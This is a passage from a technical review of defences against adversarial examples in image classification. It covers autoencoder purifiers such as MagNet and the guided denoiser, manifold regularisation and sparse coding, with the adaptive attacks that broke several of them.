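The first sum is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to each of the 32 autoencoders' reconstructions of x′. The second is small when none of the detectors rejects x′. Carlini and Wagner left a safety margin by setting their own detectors to reject 1% of normal images, although the real detectors rejected only 0.1%.

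The resulting images made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label, despite the defender's separate autoencoders, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean ℓ2 distortion was 2.25 on MNIST, compared with 1.64 for the undefended classifier, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30. MagNet therefore increased the mean distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 mean was still below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

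Random selection failed because the autoencoders had all learnt the same task from the same data, so an image that fooled 32 of them usually fooled a new one as well. Choosing from a larger collection would not help much unless its members had different weaknesses.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a similar purifier that learns to repair single-step adversarial examples with help from a second network that judges whether its output looks natural. Their attack succeeded every time. The adversarial images had a mean distortion of 4.3 from the originals, and purification increased it to 5.8 and made faint lines in the attacked digits darker.

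### Small errors that grow through the classifier

MagNet's experiments used small images. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tested denoisers on ImageNet and found a problem with judging them by pixel error. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses the image through a narrow middle layer, with a U-Net, which adds connections that carry fine detail past that layer. They trained both to minimise pixel error. The table gives their results against attacks on the classifier alone, and the figures under attack are for an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

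| Denoiser | Clean accuracy | Remaining pixel error under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 58.3% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 75.3% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, yet the classifier did slightly worse with it than with no denoiser. With the autoencoder, which left more than twice as much error as the U-Net, the classifier was much more accurate under attack. However, the autoencoder blurred clean images so badly that accuracy on them fell by 18 points.

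To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far a denoised image x̂ differed from the original x at each layer l of the classifier:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l is the output of layer l. After the U-Net, the difference was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to that of an undenoised adversarial image, and much larger than the difference caused by random noise. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. As an illustration, if each of ten layers enlarged the relative difference by 50%, a difference of 1% at the input would be about 58% at the output.

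Pixel error measures only the size of the leftover noise, but noise of the same size can affect the classifier differently. The attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on later layers, so a denoiser can remove most of it and still leave the part that causes the misclassification.

### The high-level representation guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues changed the training loss so that it measured this damage directly. Training their denoiser involves four steps:

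1. Take 30,000 clean ImageNet images and make 210,000 adversarial versions by attacking three standard classifiers, separately and together, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.
2. Give an adversarial image x* to the U-Net, which predicts the noise in it, d̂.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the denoised image, x̂ = x* − d̂.
4. Run the fixed classifier on x̂ and on the clean image x, and adjust the U-Net to reduce ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences at a high layer l.

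Predicting the noise is easier than redrawing the whole image, since a U-Net that predicts zero noise returns the input intact. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest that the method won, describes three versions of it. One compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, another compares the final class scores, and the third uses the classification loss, so it needs labelled images.

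The version that compares class scores kept 76.2% accuracy on clean images and reached 75.2% at a budget of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. A classifier trained on adversarial examples from several models reached 69.8% and 58.0% on the same adversarial images. The denoiser also worked with a classifier that was not used to guide it, raising a ResNet's accuracy at 16/255 from 38.4% to 71.7%. When Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it still reached 65.7% on the other 250.

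The denoiser came first among 107 teams in the contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. It scored 0.953 against 156 attacks submitted by the other entrants, and the runner-up scored 0.924.

Measured in pixels, the denoised images were further from the originals than the adversarial images had been. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the attacker's noise and adds noise of its own that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. The U-Net was learning to counteract particular perturbations more than to return images to the data manifold, which is the usual rationale for reconstruction defences. An attacker could look for perturbations that it did not counteract.

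### The attack on the guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but they acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. They thought this acceptable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so defences against black-box attacks matter more.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser is differentiable and deterministic, so they did not need BPDA or EOT. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the largest budget in the original tests, accuracy fell to 0% and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

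In the same paper, they tested Pixel Deflection, a purifier that randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result by denoising. Using BPDA for the replacement step, they also reduced Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0%.

Athalye and Carlini rejected the argument about realistic attackers because even a black-box attacker may know that a denoiser is there. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke MagNet without knowing its weights. The contest results suggest that the guided denoiser offers some protection when attackers prepare for many unknown defences at once, but they don't show how it would do against an attacker who trained a copy of it.

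*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim that the denoiser makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks, but this is true only of attacks that ignore the denoiser.

### Denoising the hidden layers

One response to these failures was to move the denoiser inside the classifier. Lamb and colleagues argued that the data manifold is flatter in a network's deeper layers, so a simple autoencoder can more easily recognise points that lie off it. They tested this on MNIST by comparing the reconstruction errors of adversarial and clean images. Adversarial images had clearly higher errors in the hidden layers even when the autoencoder was very small, whereas at the input the difference quickly disappeared as the autoencoder shrank.

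A fortified network replaces the output h of a hidden layer with D(E(h + n)), where n is Gaussian noise and E and D are the encoder and decoder of a small denoising autoencoder. The classifier and autoencoders train together on a sum of four losses:

- the classification loss on clean images
- the classification loss on adversarial images
- the error in rebuilding h from a noisy version of h
- the error in rebuilding the clean image's h from the adversarial image's hidden output

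An autoencoder placed very deep in the network may have nothing to correct, because by the last layers an adversarial image can already look like a normal image of the wrong class. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommend fortifying several layers.

The gains over adversarial training were small. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy rose from 96.98% to 98.09% on MNIST and from 77.90% to 79.54% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On CIFAR-10, under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.03, adversarial training alone gave 79.34% accuracy, an autoencoder at the input gave 79.77% and an autoencoder in a hidden layer gave 81.80%.

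Other results cast doubt on whether the autoencoders caused the improvement. On MNIST, an ordinary adversarially trained network with a different activation function reached 99.2% accuracy under a single-step attack, compared with 97.97% for the fortified network. Without the loss on adversarial hidden outputs, the fortified network reached 96.46%, almost the same as adversarial training alone.

The CIFAR-10 tests also used only a single-step attack. When Lamb and colleagues trained and tested at a budget of 0.3, ten times larger, the fortified network still scored 80.47%. A budget that large can wash out much of a photograph, so the attack was probably failing. Single-step examples computed from the correct label can contain clues to that label, which Liao and colleagues mention and which may be the reason. Lamb and colleagues did check for gradient masking on Fashion-MNIST, where PGD succeeded,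 as it should, when given a large enough budget. They also acknowledged showing a benefit only in combination with adversarial training.

### Training the autoencoder against an adaptive attacker

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, kept the purifier at the input but changed the attack used in training. The guided denoiser had learned from a fixed collection of images that fooled the classifier alone. Vaishnavi and colleagues ran PGD through the autoencoder and classifier together at every training step, and adjusted only the autoencoder:

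min over g of E[ max over δ of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) ]

This is the objective of adversarial training with the classifier's weights frozen. During training, the classifier was switched at random among three so that one autoencoder would suit several classifiers.

On CIFAR-10, against PGD attacks on the whole system with a budget of 8/255, the results were close to or better than those of adversarial training.

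| Classifier | Adversarial training | Ordinary classifier with trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.89% | 45.34% |
| VGG-19 | 39.73% | 42.94% |
| Small convolutional network | 36.40% | 45.16% |

This improves on the guided denoiser's 0%, although Vaishnavi and colleagues did not have AutoAttack, which appeared a year later and usually lowers such figures. The weakest classifier gained the most, plausibly because the autoencoder, a U-Net, was doing much of the image recognition.

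When the autoencoder was trained on the classification loss alone, it learned to encode information in a form specific to the classifier it trained with. People could not recognise the images it produced. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 90.44% with that classifier but 11.85% with one it had not trained with, and clean accuracy with the second classifier was only 28.75%.

Adding a penalty for pixel error made the images recognisable again and raised robust accuracy with the unfamiliar classifier to 85.33%. On Fashion-MNIST the same method reached 49.67%, below the 61.28% that the second classifier reached with its own adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the protection did not transfer to unfamiliar classifiers. These results limit the hope, raised by Li and colleagues the same year, that one trained autoencoder could protect many classifiers.

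Training on pixel error alone was not enough either. An autoencoder trained this way on the same adaptive attacks reached 89.20% on MNIST but 21.87% on Fashion-MNIST, where the version trained on classification loss reached 68.29%. This fits the error amplification that Liao and colleagues had found on ImageNet.

### Descending the reconstruction error

The autoencoder can also guide changes to the image without replacing it. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, trained a denoising autoencoder r on Gaussian noise and then, for each input, repeatedly moved the image itself in the direction that lowers its reconstruction error:

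xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α ∇ₓ‖xₜ − r(xₜ)‖²

The aim was to avoid the blurring caused by passing an image through the network. The Gaussian example shows why this can work. In a direction with spread s, the reconstruction error is the input's component multiplied by σ²/(s² + σ²), and the gradient of the squared error contains that factor squared. With σ = 0.25, one pass through the denoiser removes 96% of a component with s = 0.05 and 6% of one with s = 1. Many small descent steps that remove the same 96% of the first component remove only about 1% of the second. Descent therefore preserves more of the natural content in directions with large spread, but also more of any perturbation that an attacker puts there.

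Lower reconstruction error does not always mean a more natural image. By the score identity, the error is zero wherever the density is flat, including at a local minimum between two classes as well as at a local maximum.

On CIFAR-10, passing the image through the autoencoder once gave 79.0% clean accuracy and 36.7% under an iterative attack on the classifier alone, apparently with a budget of 8/255. The best version of the descent method gave 90.8% and 72.9%. This version skipped images whose reconstruction error was already normal and added a little random noise at each step.

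Kalaria and colleagues then designed two adaptive attacks. One approximated the whole descent by a single pass through the autoencoder, and accuracy under this attack was 68.0%. The other included the reconstruction error in its loss to find misclassified images with low reconstruction error, and accuracy was 50.7%. For comparison, they reported 48.3% accuracy for adversarial training under the ordinary iterative attack.

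These attacks are too weak to establish the claim. Kalaria and colleagues described the purifier as non-differentiable, but each step is an ordinary neural network calculation, and an attacker can differentiate through 15 or so steps. The team tried neither this nor an attack that averaged over the random noise. Even a fairly simple attack that took the purifier into account reduced accuracy by 22 points.

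### Gaussian noise or attack examples

The designers of these defences disagreed about what an autoencoder should learn to remove. Meng and Chen wanted to train without attack examples. They pointed to an earlier detector that raised many false alarms on normal images when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones. A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise needs no attack examples, but it relies on the assumption that the harmful part of a perturbation lies in directions where natural images vary little. An adaptive attacker has reason to choose perturbations that violate this assumption. In tests by Kalaria and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.9% after a single pass through a Gaussian-trained denoiser when the attack took the autoencoder into account.

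Training on a fixed set of attack examples assumes that future perturbations will resemble them. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their denoiser depended on how representative its training attacks were. It generalised to attacks computed on a classifier left out of training, with 72.2% accuracy at 16/255, but those attacks, like the training examples, were computed without the denoiser. Training on more examples of this kind would not have made it robust to PGD computed through the denoiser and classifier together.

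Vaishnavi and colleagues made a narrower assumption by generating new attacks against the current autoencoder throughout training. The attacker may choose any direction, but the method assumes that the perturbation stays within the chosen norm and budget and that PGD is good at finding the worst one. They acknowledged that the system might remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The method also loses much of the computational advantage that made purifiers attractive, because every training step includes an attack of 10 steps on CIFAR-10 or 40 on MNIST, although a single training run can cover several classifiers.

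## Manifold regularisation

Manifold regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when the network's output changes quickly around natural images. Unlike a denoiser, which changes the image before classification, it usually leaves the image alone. The finished system has no purifier, so an attacker can compute the gradients of the classifier f(x) directly.

Researchers use the name for several different penalties. Some measure change only along the data manifold, and others measure it in every direction.

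### The penalty along the manifold

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the method to Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, who introduced it in 2006 for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. The classical penalty on a function f is

‖f‖²_I = ∫_M ‖∇_M f(x)‖² dP(x)

where M is the data manifold, P is the distribution of the data on it, and ∇_M f is the part of f's gradient that points along M. The penalty is high when f changes quickly where data are common. It needs no labels, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

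Training then minimises the classification loss plus γ_I‖f‖²_I plus γ_K‖f‖²_K. The last term penalises complexity over the whole input space, for example by keeping the weights small. The coefficients γ_I and γ_K set the strength of each penalty.

The linear example from the first section shows why the last term matters for adversarial examples. If the data lie in a flat subspace S and the score is w·x, the gradient along the manifold is Pw, so the classical penalty equals ‖Pw‖². This penalty ignores the part of w perpendicular to S, which is the part that off-manifold perturbations act on. Projecting the input onto S removes the effect of that part but leaves a shift of up to ε‖Pw‖ in the score, which the manifold penalty would reduce. In this simple case the two methods are complementary, and neither is sufficient alone.

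### The neighbour graph

Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so the integral has to be approximated from samples. The usual approximation treats the N training images as points in a graph and gives each pair a weight w_ij that is large when the images are close, such as exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/s), where s sets the scale. If W is the table of weights and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of W, then L = D − W is called the graph Laplacian, and

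fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

where f_i is the network's output for image i. Expanding the square on the right gives the two terms fᵀDf and −fᵀWf.

For example, three images in a row might have links only between neighbours, each with weight 1. If the end images have scores of 0 and 1, a middle score of 0.5 makes the change gradual and gives a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a middle score of 0 gives a penalty of 1.

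This works when the samples are dense enough for neighbours to resemble each other, but training photographs are usually far apart. With s = 4, two images 10 apart have a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so the graph has almost no links and the penalty has almost no effect. Raising s to 100 increases that weight to 0.37, but also gives images 15 apart a weight of 0.11, so the graph starts to link largely unrelated images. Lee, Choi and Yoon (2015), in *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks Using Adversarial Examples*, make the same objection to earlier attempts to combine neighbour graphs with deep networks, arguing that even the nearest training images have too little in common in a space with so many dimensions.

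One solution is to measure how the network responds to small changes in a single image instead of comparing different images. The next three methods all do this in some form.

### The deep contractive network

Gu and Rigazio turned to this approach after finding that their autoencoders made the combined system easier to attack. They borrowed the penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which adds the size of the encoder's Jacobian to the reconstruction error. Their version for a classifier with output y minimises

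Σ [ L(t, y) + λ‖∂y/∂x‖ ]

over the training images, where t is the correct label and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The network pays for any sensitivity to its input, on or off the manifold.

Computing the full Jacobian during training was too expensive, so the deep contractive network penalises each layer separately:

Σ [ L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖ ]

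where hⱼ is the output of layer j and h₀ is the image. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm cannot exceed the product of their norms. Making each layer less sensitive therefore limits the sensitivity of the whole network. The limit can be much stricter than necessary, because two layers may each be sensitive in directions that do not line up. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that the layer-wise penalty restricts what the network can learn and does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem.

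They tested it on MNIST with an attack that has no fixed budget and searches for a small perturbation that causes misclassification. The table gives the error on clean images and the average distortion the attack needed.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, contractive | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
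| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack still succeeded on every image, but it needed 8% to 27% more distortion, whereas adding an autoencoder had reduced the distortion needed. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since this test. A stronger attack would probably find smaller perturbations for both kinds of network, and might narrow the gap between them.

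Adding Gaussian noise to the training images achieved much of the effect of the contractive penalty. For the network with 200 units per layer, noise with σ = 0.1 at the input raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and noise at every layer raised it to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty. Combining the penalty with input noise gave 0.108.

### Why small noise acts as a contractive penalty

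The similarity has a mathematical explanation, which Gu and Rigazio credit to Alain and Bengio. It applies to denoising autoencoders as well as classifiers. Suppose r is an autoencoder with Jacobian J, and training adds noise σz to an image x. For small σ,

r(x + σz) ≈ r(x) + σJz

The average of ‖Jz‖² over Gaussian z is ‖J‖², the squared Frobenius norm, and the terms containing a single z average to zero. The denoising loss is therefore approximately

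E‖r(x + σz) − x‖² ≈ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J(x)‖²

The first term on the right is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is a contractive penalty on the reconstruction, whose strength depends on the noise level. The full expansion has another term of order σ², which depends on the curvature of r. This term is multiplied by the reconstruction error, so it is negligible when the autoencoder reconstructs clean images well.

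The two remaining terms have different minima. If r multiplies the input by a along a single direction in which the data have standard deviation s, the loss is (1 − a)²s² + σ²a², which is lowest at a = s²/(s² + σ²). This is the ideal denoiser's shrinkage factor for Gaussian data, and it is smallest in the directions where images vary least.

A denoising autoencoder mainly reduces sensitivity to changes that move an input off the data manifold, while the classical manifold penalty makes the classifier's output vary less along the manifold. The contractive penalty on a classifier reduces sensitivity in both kinds of direction, and only the classification loss opposes it. The penalty can therefore suppress sensitivity to natural variation that does not affect the label, such as a change of lighting, even though an autoencoder would have to preserve that variation to reconstruct the input.

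### Comparing an image with its adversarial version

Lee, Choi and Yoon replaced the missing neighbours with adversarial examples. Their method takes one gradient step of length β from each training image,

x′ = x + β · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖

and adds to the training loss

Φ = (1/2n) Σ ‖a(xᵢ) − a(x′ᵢ)‖²

where n is the number of images and a(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, which they treat as the image's position on a learned manifold. Adversarial training tells the network which label to give x′. This loss tells it to represent x′ in the same way as x. The gradient is meaningless in an untrained network, so they add the new loss only after some ordinary training.

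The step length was 2 on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value applies to preprocessed pixel values, so it is not directly comparable to the usual budgets.

Lee and colleagues describe the network as more resilient to adversarial examples, but they report accuracy only on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 89.84%, the same as an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. A network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reached 89.10%. On MNIST a convolutional version reached 99.54%, against 99.48% with dropout alone.

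Their evidence for resilience is the distance between a(x) and a(x′), which fell to 3.57 in a layer of 1,024 units. That is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.11 per unit, where the outputs ranged from 0 to 2.74. The distance is informative only when compared with the distances between classes, because a network can reduce all of them by making its outputs smaller. Two measures of class separation were calculated on clean images. The Dunn index rose from 0.0297 to 0.0433, but the silhouette coefficient did not change significantly. Training also used single-step perturbations, and earlier experiments had shown that networks can learn to resist these while remaining weak against iterative attacks.

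### Resampling around each image

Jin and Rinard returned to the graph Laplacian and solved the distance problem by creating neighbours at random. They make perturbed copies of each training image and build the graph from the copies. Two copies on opposite corners of the region allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are about 3.5 apart, so with s = 4 their weight is about 0.05, billions of times the weight of two images separated by 10. Comparisons between copies of the same image then dominate the penalty. With one pair of opposite copies per image and equal weights, it reduces to

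(1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ + ρᵢ) − f(xᵢ − ρᵢ)‖²

where every entry of ρᵢ is randomly +ε or −ε.

Jin and Rinard prove that the resampled Laplacian converges to the same operator as the original if the perturbation size ε is smaller than the scale √s. But the original measures the gradient along the manifold only as s shrinks to zero, so ε has to shrink to zero too. In training, ε is fixed, and random perturbations of that size mostly leave the manifold. If f is a single score and nearly linear around x, the average squared difference is 4ε²‖∇f(x)‖², which penalises the whole gradient. In practice, the method is therefore closer to the deep contractive network than to the classical manifold penalty.

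Random copies also rarely come near the worst perturbation. For a linear score that depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst allowed perturbation shifts the score about 55 (√3072) times as much as a typical random corner of the allowed region does. The average over random corners still measures the size of the gradient, but only if the network is close to linear throughout the region.

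A second penalty encourages this. In a network of rectified linear units, each unit passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones, so the network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay active. Jin and Rinard penalise differences in this pattern between the two copies, using

|tanh(αu) − tanh(αv)|

where u and v are a unit's inputs for the two copies, and α controls how sharply the function separates positive from negative.

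### What stronger attacks found

The first version of the paper reported 90.91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.08% robust accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. Both figures were well above those for adversarial training.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) re-tested a network from this work with 90.84% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 77.68%. Robust accuracy fell to 52.77% under PGD with a different loss, 1.35% under AutoAttack, and 0.89% under the paper's own attack, which learns good starting directions from its earlier successes. For most of the adversarially trained networks in the same test, robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack differed by only a few percentage points.

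The attack's starting direction also affected accuracy far more than it should. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of steps, the network kept 24.82% accuracy when the attack started in deliberately poor directions and 7.75% when it started in learned ones. A network trained on adversarial examples and extra unlabelled images kept 59.81% and 59.63% respectively. This dependence suggests that the first network's gradients were misleading over much of the allowed region, so the original 70% was probably a result of gradient masking.

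A later version of Jin and Rinard's paper gives much lower figures, which are more credible because the evaluation includes AutoAttack. A new network had an accuracy of 69.95% on clean inputs, 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under the full AutoAttack suite. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training.

Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That network therefore kept 51% of its correct classifications under attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy), compared with 53% for Jin and Rinard's. The regularised network is therefore about as stable on the images it classifies correctly, but its clean accuracy is much lower.

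Jin and Rinard also tested a network with exact verification, which checks every perturbation within the budget instead of searching for a successful one. They proved that 21% of images were safe at 8/255. No attack within that budget can lower this figure, so some of the robustness is real.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023), which compares defences against several kinds of attack, describes the method as the only one its authors know of that uses no knowledge of the attack it will face. The method doesn't use the attack algorithm, but the random perturbations in its later version grew during training to 8 brightness steps, which matches the ℓ∞ test budget. The network's 57.53% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of AutoAttack is therefore better evidence than the ℓ∞ result that the protection extends beyond the changes it trained on.

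### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

The linear example suggests combining a projection with a classifier trained to be stable on the projected images. Li, Yin and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, do something similar with a learned autoencoder M. They first train M to reproduce clean images, then freeze it and run adversarial training through it:

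min over F of E[ max over δ of L(F(M(x + δ)), y) ]

Only the classifier F changes, whereas Vaishnavi and colleagues froze the classifier and trained the autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, M has three convolutional layers with three filters each.

They also use M in adversarial distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the outputs of a larger, robust teacher. Both networks take M's reconstructions as input. One version searches for the perturbation that makes the two networks' outputs differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher on both clean and perturbed images.

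The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | Single step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% |
| The same with M | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| Adversarial distillation | 85.45% | 61.03% | 56.50% | 51.15% |
| The same with M | 85.27% | 82.45% | 85.06% | 85.15% |
| Distillation without adversarial examples | 87.82% | 41.24% | 9.39% | 1.86% |
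| The same with M | 88.46% | 64.52% | 68.10% | 77.74% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, adding M to adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.18% to 33.68%.

These gains were almost certainly measured against attacks that ignored the autoencoder. Li, Yin and colleagues state that M "must remain undetected by the adversary", because an attacker who targeted M and F together would greatly weaken M's effect. Their training procedure already computes such attacks, so testing against one would have required little extra work.

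The figures also show several of the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed. With M in place, a single-step attack does more damage than PGD, and attacks transferred from another model do more still. PGD examples made for a separately trained ResNet-34 reduced the adversarially trained system's accuracy to 61.13%, compared with 82.19% under the supposedly white-box PGD. Without M, accuracy on the same transferred examples was 61.27%, so the autoencoder made almost no difference against this attack. It did help in some other transfer tests, adding about five points against transferred AutoAttack examples after 200 epochs of training.

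Li, Yin and colleagues propose hiding the autoencoder M by choosing it at random from a large group and keeping others in reserve. MagNet relied on the same idea, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it by attacking many of their own autoencoders at once.

The system would probably withstand an adaptive attack better than MagNet did, because F was trained on perturbations computed through M. A reasonable guess for its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is around 50%, close to that of ordinary adversarial training, and the reported 82% does not support a higher estimate.

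### Labels and class boundaries

All of these penalties assume that the correct label rarely changes over the distances at which they compare outputs. Image datasets have been found to fall into disconnected pieces, and the piece an image belongs to is a good predictor of its class, which supports this assumption. If every piece contained a single class, a classifier could give the same correct output across each piece, and it would then have no errors and a classical penalty of zero.

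The assumption fails when a graph links images of different classes. In the first version of their method, Jin and Rinard compared images within random training batches. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about nine in ten of those pairs had different labels. The penalty pushed the outputs for these pairs together while the classification loss pushed them apart. Weighting pairs by distance helps only if closer images are much more likely to share a label. This version alone still gave 22% accuracy under PGD, but the gradient masking found in the full method makes that figure hard to trust.

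Penalties that compare an image with its own perturbed copies avoid this problem as long as the perturbation is small. Lee and colleagues warn that a large enough perturbation turns an image into a real example of another class, and the penalty then trains the network to ignore a real difference between classes. They recommend keeping the perturbation size β near the smallest distances between images of the same class. The distance to the nearest image of a different class would be a more direct guide, because it limits how far a label can safely extend.

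Where two classes meet on a connected manifold, the classifier's score f must change somewhere. Suppose f must rise from 0 to 1 along a line on which the data have density p. The classical penalty is then ∫ p(x) f′(x)² dx, and the f that minimises it has slope proportional to 1/p(x), so the score changes ten times faster where images are ten times rarer. The penalty therefore moves the class boundary into sparse regions, away from most images, which increases the perturbation needed to cross it.

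If there is no sparse region between the classes, some images will lie within ε of the boundary wherever it is placed, and an attacker can change their labels even if the score's gradient is small. Reducing the gradient does not by itself move the boundary. If f is a score whose sign determines the label, the distance from x to the boundary is roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Dividing f by ten reduces a squared-gradient penalty a hundredfold but leaves this distance, and every label, unchanged. The penalty adds robustness only when the classification loss keeps |f(x)| large while the gradient shrinks, and too strong a penalty lowers accuracy. A network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly stable, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10% with or without an attack.

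## Sparse coding

Sparse coding tries to remove the attacker's perturbation from the image before classification, whereas manifold regularisation leaves it in and makes the classifier less sensitive to it. Sparse coding uses a more flexible version of the projection in the linear example. It assumes that each image lies close to one of a very large number of small subspaces, rather than that all images lie close to the same flat subspace.

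The model is

x ≈ Dα

where D is a dictionary, a matrix whose columns are small patterns called atoms, and α is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In an image dictionary the atoms are typically short edges, bars and patches of colour. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the input has dimensions, so there are many ways to build the same input, and sparse coding looks for one that uses few atoms.

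Any K atoms span a subspace of at most K dimensions, so the inputs that K atoms can build form a union of such subspaces. A defence based on this model assumes that natural inputs lie near the union and that a bounded perturbation does not change which atoms are active. If both assumptions hold, rebuilding the input from its active atoms removes the part of the perturbation outside their subspace.

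Projecting each image onto its own subspace can help where projecting all images onto a single subspace cannot. In the linear example, a trained classifier's weights w lay in the same subspace as all the data, so projecting onto that subspace did not remove perturbations along w. When images lie in many subspaces, w combines what the classifier learned from all of them, and only part of w lies in the subspace of any one image. The projection then removes perturbations along the rest of w.

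The union of subspaces can also become too large to be useful. Choosing 15 atoms from 500 gives about 2 × 10²⁸ possible subspaces. If the inputs are patches with only 48 values, one of those subspaces will pass close to almost any patch, natural or not. A larger dictionary therefore reproduces both natural detail and adversarial perturbations more faithfully.

### Computing the code

The usual way to find α is to solve

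min over α of ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. Penalising the number of non-zero coefficients would be more direct, but it would make the problem non-convex, so an algorithm could get stuck at a poor solution. Training learns the dictionary D from clean images by alternately finding the codes with D fixed and improving D with the codes fixed.

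If the atoms are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), the solution is to compute each projection v = dᵢ·x and shrink it towards zero by λ:

S_λ(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − λ, 0)

Overlapping atoms need an iterative method, such as

αₜ₊₁ = S_ηλ(αₜ + ηDᵀ(x − Dαₜ))

where η is a step size. Each step rebuilds the input, compares what is missing with every atom, adjusts the coefficients accordingly and shrinks them.

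The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) reaches the same solution through a model of competing neurons. Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*, give its dynamics as

du/dt = −u + Dᵀx − (DᵀDα − α), with α = S_λ(u)

Each atom has an internal state u. The term −u makes the state decay, and Dᵀx drives it in proportion to the atom's match with the input. The last term suppresses the atom in proportion to its overlap with other active atoms. When the system settles, u − α = Dᵀ(x − Dα), so each active atom's match with the reconstruction error has size λ, and each inactive atom's match has size at most λ. These are the conditions for a minimum of the problem above.

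Suppose two atoms of length 1 have an overlap of d₁·d₂ = 0.8, the input is x = 2d₁ and the threshold is λ = 0.5. The projections are 2 and 1.6, so thresholding them alone would keep both atoms. In the LCA, the first atom settles at a coefficient of 1.5 and suppresses the second by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. That leaves the second at 0.4, below the threshold, so the code contains only the atom that produced the input.

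The LCA typically needs hundreds of steps. Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (*WARP-LCA*, 2024) trained a network to predict a good starting state. On Tiny ImageNet, the method matched the image quality of 1,000 ordinary steps in fewer than 100. They tested how it affects classification under Gaussian noise, which is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.

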